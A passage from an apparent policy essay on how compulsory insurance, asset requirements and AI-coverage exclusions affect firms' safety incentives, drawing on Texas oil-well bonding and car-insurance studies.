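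Lawmakers could require minimum assets instead of insurance. That rule does not make anyone less careful, but it shuts out small firms whose products are worth having. In Shavell's analysis, compulsory insurance is better when insurers can observe care, and either rule may be better when they cannot. The required cover should sometimes be less than the full harm, because some people could not afford the premium. That concern is weaker for firms, which can borrow against future profits.

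The case for either requirement also depends on who gets hurt. If the victims are customers who understand the risk, they will pay less for a dangerous product, so the firm already has a reason to make it safer. The delivery driver and the neighbour in the warehouse fire did not choose the controller, so the risk to them would not have lowered its price.

Later work suggests that this version understates the problem. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, consider care that makes accidents smaller instead of rarer, and conclude that a complete ban on judgment-proof parties could be the best policy. For example, the battery firm, with only $1 million, would have no financial reason to install a temperature cut-off that reduced the fire's harm from $10 million to $4 million, because it would be ruined either way.

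### When losing cover makes a firm more careful

A solvent firm can react in the opposite way. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets has $10 million of cover at a flat premium, so it does not test. If its insurer then excludes AI, the firm bears the whole expected loss of $200,000 a year, and testing becomes worthwhile. The effect of an exclusion on safety depends on the firm's assets and on how the insurer had been pricing the cover.

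| After an insurer withdraws $10 million of cover | The insurer had charged everyone the same | The insurer had rewarded testing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with $50 million | Starts testing | Keeps testing |
| Firm with $1 million | Still does not test | Stops testing |

Shavell's 1986 paper similarly concludes that under a ban on liability insurance, people who would otherwise have bought it take more care if insurers could not have observed how careful they were, and less care if insurers could have. The Soviet Union banned such insurance, apparently because officials feared it would weaken deterrence. The American rule against insuring punitive damages rests partly on the same concern.

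A firm without cover can also reduce its risk by using less AI. A contractor, for example, might not use it for structural work. This prevents harm only if the alternative is safer. In the comparison by Waymo and Swiss Re, human drivers produced roughly ten times as many claims per mile as the driverless cars. A taxi company that went back to human drivers because it could not insure its software would probably injure more people.

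### Texas makes its drillers post bonds

The best evidence on compulsory cover for firms comes from the oil industry. Somebody has to plug a well when it stops producing, and a small company could avoid the cost by going bankrupt. In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond, a promise by another company to pay the state if the operator did not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set the price of each bond based on the operator's finances and safety record, which resembles the third row of the battery firm's table.

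Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the staggered start of Texas's bond requirement for oil and gas operators. Each operator had to post a bond at its first yearly licence renewal from March 2002, and the Railroad Commission, which regulates the industry in the state, had already assigned the renewal months. For a year, some firms had bonds and others did not yet need them. Firms could not choose their months, so the two groups were otherwise alike.

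About one operator in ten left the industry in an ordinary year. Boomhower found that the bond requirement raised this share by 5 to 7 percentage points in its first year. Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28 per cent left, compared with 7 per cent of the largest fifth. The smaller operators that stayed produced about 5 per cent less once they had bonds. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output, which suggests that the bonds caused the drop.

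| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Abandoned wells for each site of a departing firm | Down 65 per cent |
| Breaches of water protection rules | Down 24 per cent |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases) for each active rig | Down 69 per cent, or 51 per cent when compared with Louisiana |

The evidence that bonds drove out small firms and cut their output is strong, because the state's calendar determined which firms needed a bond first. The evidence on accidents is weaker. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so the accident figure compares the whole state before and after the law. Something else might have made drilling safer in the same years, although the Louisiana comparison rules out causes that affected both states equally, and Boomhower found that the Texas regulator's other new rules in 2001 and 2002 were mainly procedural.

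Much of the improvement came from small drillers with the worst environmental records leaving and production moving to larger firms with better ones. A similar rule for software that controls physical equipment would probably also work partly by closing start-ups. Some would be reckless, but others would have useful products and no safety record to show an insurer. Bond issuers also had an easier job than AI insurers, since the state already knew roughly what it costs to plug a well.

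Bonds have not solved the problem in Texas, where the Texas Tribune (2025) reported nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed, out of more than 150,000 inactive ones. The bonds are too small. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that in the 15 states that account for nearly all American oil and gas production, the money set aside covers less than 2 per cent of an estimated $151.3 billion clean-up cost. Similarly, a $1 million policy would cover only 1 per cent of victims' losses from a $100 million AI accident.

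Firms can also move a risk to a company with fewer assets to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed hundreds of thousands of wells as they changed owners. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's summary, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), large companies in four states passed low-value wells to smaller and less profitable ones, and these transfers were associated with greater environmental risk. The transfers may also have saved money, because small firms can be better at running old wells. An AI company could do something similar by putting its riskiest product into a subsidiary with few assets, or by licensing it to a start-up.

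Government regulators may not compensate for reduced spending on safety. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes regulators who do not enforce clean-up laws against financially weak oil, gas and coal companies, apparently because enforcement could bankrupt the companies and leave the state to pay for the clean-up. A regulator that had already let an underinsured AI firm operate in hospitals or power stations might hesitate to enforce safety rules against it for the same reason.

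### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

Compulsory insurance for drivers seems to have made driving less safe. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) studied the 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Only a few states required car insurance in 1970, but 45 did by 1997.

Cohen and Dehejia looked at what happened when a state changed its law, because insured and uninsured drivers differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison to show what insurance does. Most people already had insurance and some never bought it, so any effect of new insurance should come from drivers who bought it only because they had to. The study also left out states and years with "no-fault" rules, which limit accident lawsuits and which states often adopted in the same legislation.

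NBER's *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities* (2003) reports that compulsory insurance laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from 12.9 per cent, and that each point of that fall brought 2 per cent more traffic deaths. Together, these figures imply nearly 5 per cent more deaths in a state that made insurance compulsory. The working paper estimates that no-fault rules separately raised deaths by about 6 per cent, while the NBER summary puts the rise at about 10 per cent.

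This method shows causation only if the laws changed road deaths through insurance alone. A state that tightened its insurance rules might have changed its policing or drink-driving laws at about the same time. Cohen and Dehejia also expected drivers who stayed uninsured to become more careful, since an accident would now expose them as lawbreakers. If so, the true effect on newly insured drivers is larger than the estimate. However, one earlier study found that compulsory insurance had no significant effect on deaths, and studies of no-fault rules have variously found that deaths rose, fell or stayed the same.

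A later paper, *On the Road Again*, examines how much insurance each state required from 1982 to 2006. Increases in the required minimum were associated with slightly higher death rates. This evidence is weaker because a state that raises its minimum may differ from others in unmeasured ways.

Car and oil insurance could have opposite effects on safety because the insurers can see different things. A car insurer learns about a driver's crashes and convictions, but in those years it couldn't know whether the driver had been speeding or tired. A company that guarantees a driller can check the driller's finances and record with the state. Drivers also risk their own lives, which should make them careful whatever their policy says. An AI firm's managers don't face that risk, so insurance at a flat price could reduce their care more than drivers'.

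### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that can observe how careful its customers are, and charge careless ones more, acts partly as a safety regulator. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the general case in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). An insurer sees thousands of accidents and loses money if it misjudges them, so it may know more about preventing them than a court or a government agency. It can inspect customers' premises, lower premiums for safer customers, require precautions as a condition of cover, or refuse to insure.

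Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the information and the motive to make their customers safer. If an insurer pays for research that makes factories safer, its competitors benefit too. An insurer can also make money from a dangerous customer by charging a high enough premium, and customers eventually buy less insurance if accidents become rarer. A safety measure may also cost a customer more than the premium discount it earns.

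Supporters rely heavily on a few successes. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied the files of closed malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong. They credit it with practices that helped sharply reduce deaths and made insurance easier to obtain. The timing fits, but hospitals were also adopting monitors that warn when a patient is short of oxygen, and the project had no comparison group of hospitals that did not use its findings. The project shows that insurers' records can reveal the causes of accidents, but it cannot show how many of the lives saved were due to insurance.

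Trout and colleagues also want insurers to fund an AI safety institute modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings. A crash test can prove that one car protects its driver better than another, but it is harder to know how much the ratings changed what carmakers built, because government standards and seat-belt use were improving too. Their third example is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address electrical hazards. All three examples were chosen because they went well, so they show that insurers can help prevent accidents but not how often they do.

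Cyber insurance is the closest recent test, and the insurers' own assessment is mixed. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, reports that insurers often demand minimum security standards before selling a policy and warn customers about new weaknesses. For smaller policyholders, payouts cover close to 70 per cent of the cost of an incident.

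But they also concede that the promise that insurers will improve their customers' security "is yet to be fully realised". Most insurers still struggle to assess the risk because they see little of what happens inside a client's systems. Customers underuse the prevention services included in their policies, partly because they fear that what they reveal will raise their premiums. Intuitive Surgical's insurers had the same difficulty. The report comes from a body with an interest in praising insurance, so its admissions are more credible than its claims of success.

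Insurers could probably enforce AI precautions that are easy to check. Shavell expected them to reward equipment that is cheap to verify, and to have more trouble with behaviour, such as how well a power company trains its operators. Cyber insurers can check whether a customer requires a second proof of identity at login, and an AI insurer could likewise confirm that a boiler has a temperature cut-off that software cannot override. Judging whether a developer tested an update properly is much harder, and a firm that wanted a discount could run many easy tests to look careful.

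Insurers may not currently be examining their customers' AI risk very closely. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap only suggests that underwriters are too optimistic. If they are, careful and careless firms pay much the same premium, as in the last row of the battery firm's table.

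### Whether the retreat slows adoption

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries more about whether firms will use AI at all than about how much care they take. Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Allen proposes four policy measures to develop an AI insurance market and argues that insurance should speed up adoption. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act for a similar reason.

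There is little evidence that missing cover is slowing the use of AI today. Trout and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI over fears of errors and malfunctions, and they link this to the finding that more than 90 per cent want insurance designed for AI. But leaders who fear errors might slow down even with perfect insurance, and they were not asked whether a policy would have changed their minds. Trout and colleagues also report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025. ISO's exclusions took effect only in January 2026, so that growth does not show that they are harmless, but it does show how strong demand was before they began.

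Slower adoption is not always a loss. If a fair premium is more than a product is worth, the firm should drop the product, as the battery firm would. Slower adoption does harm when insurers who cannot estimate the risk refuse cover at any price, because good products then disappear along with bad ones.

A hospital group or a large manufacturer has a great deal to lose from an uninsured accident and is likely to hesitate before using AI, while a start-up with $1 million can lose no more than that, however much harm it causes. Insurers' withdrawal could therefore shift risky uses of AI from firms that can pay their victims to firms that cannot, the reverse of what the bonds did in Texas.

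### What is known about AI firms

No published study appears to have measured whether AI firms spend more or less on safety when they lose insurance coverage for injuries. Single cases cannot settle the question. Tesla mostly insures itself, which should have given it a strong reason to be careful, yet it lost the Benavides case.

The new exclusions could provide a test much like the one in Texas. CGL policies usually last a year and renew in different months, so two similar firms may lose their cover for generative AI several months apart. Researchers could compare what the two spend on testing while only one is covered. This comparison would be less clean than Boomhower's, because the Railroad Commission assigned renewal months to everyone, whereas an insurer chooses which customers get the exclusion and may pick those it already thinks are careless. Firms can also switch insurers. Serious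 injuries are so rare that researchers would have to count precautions instead of accidents, and insurers and their customers would have to share records that both now keep private.
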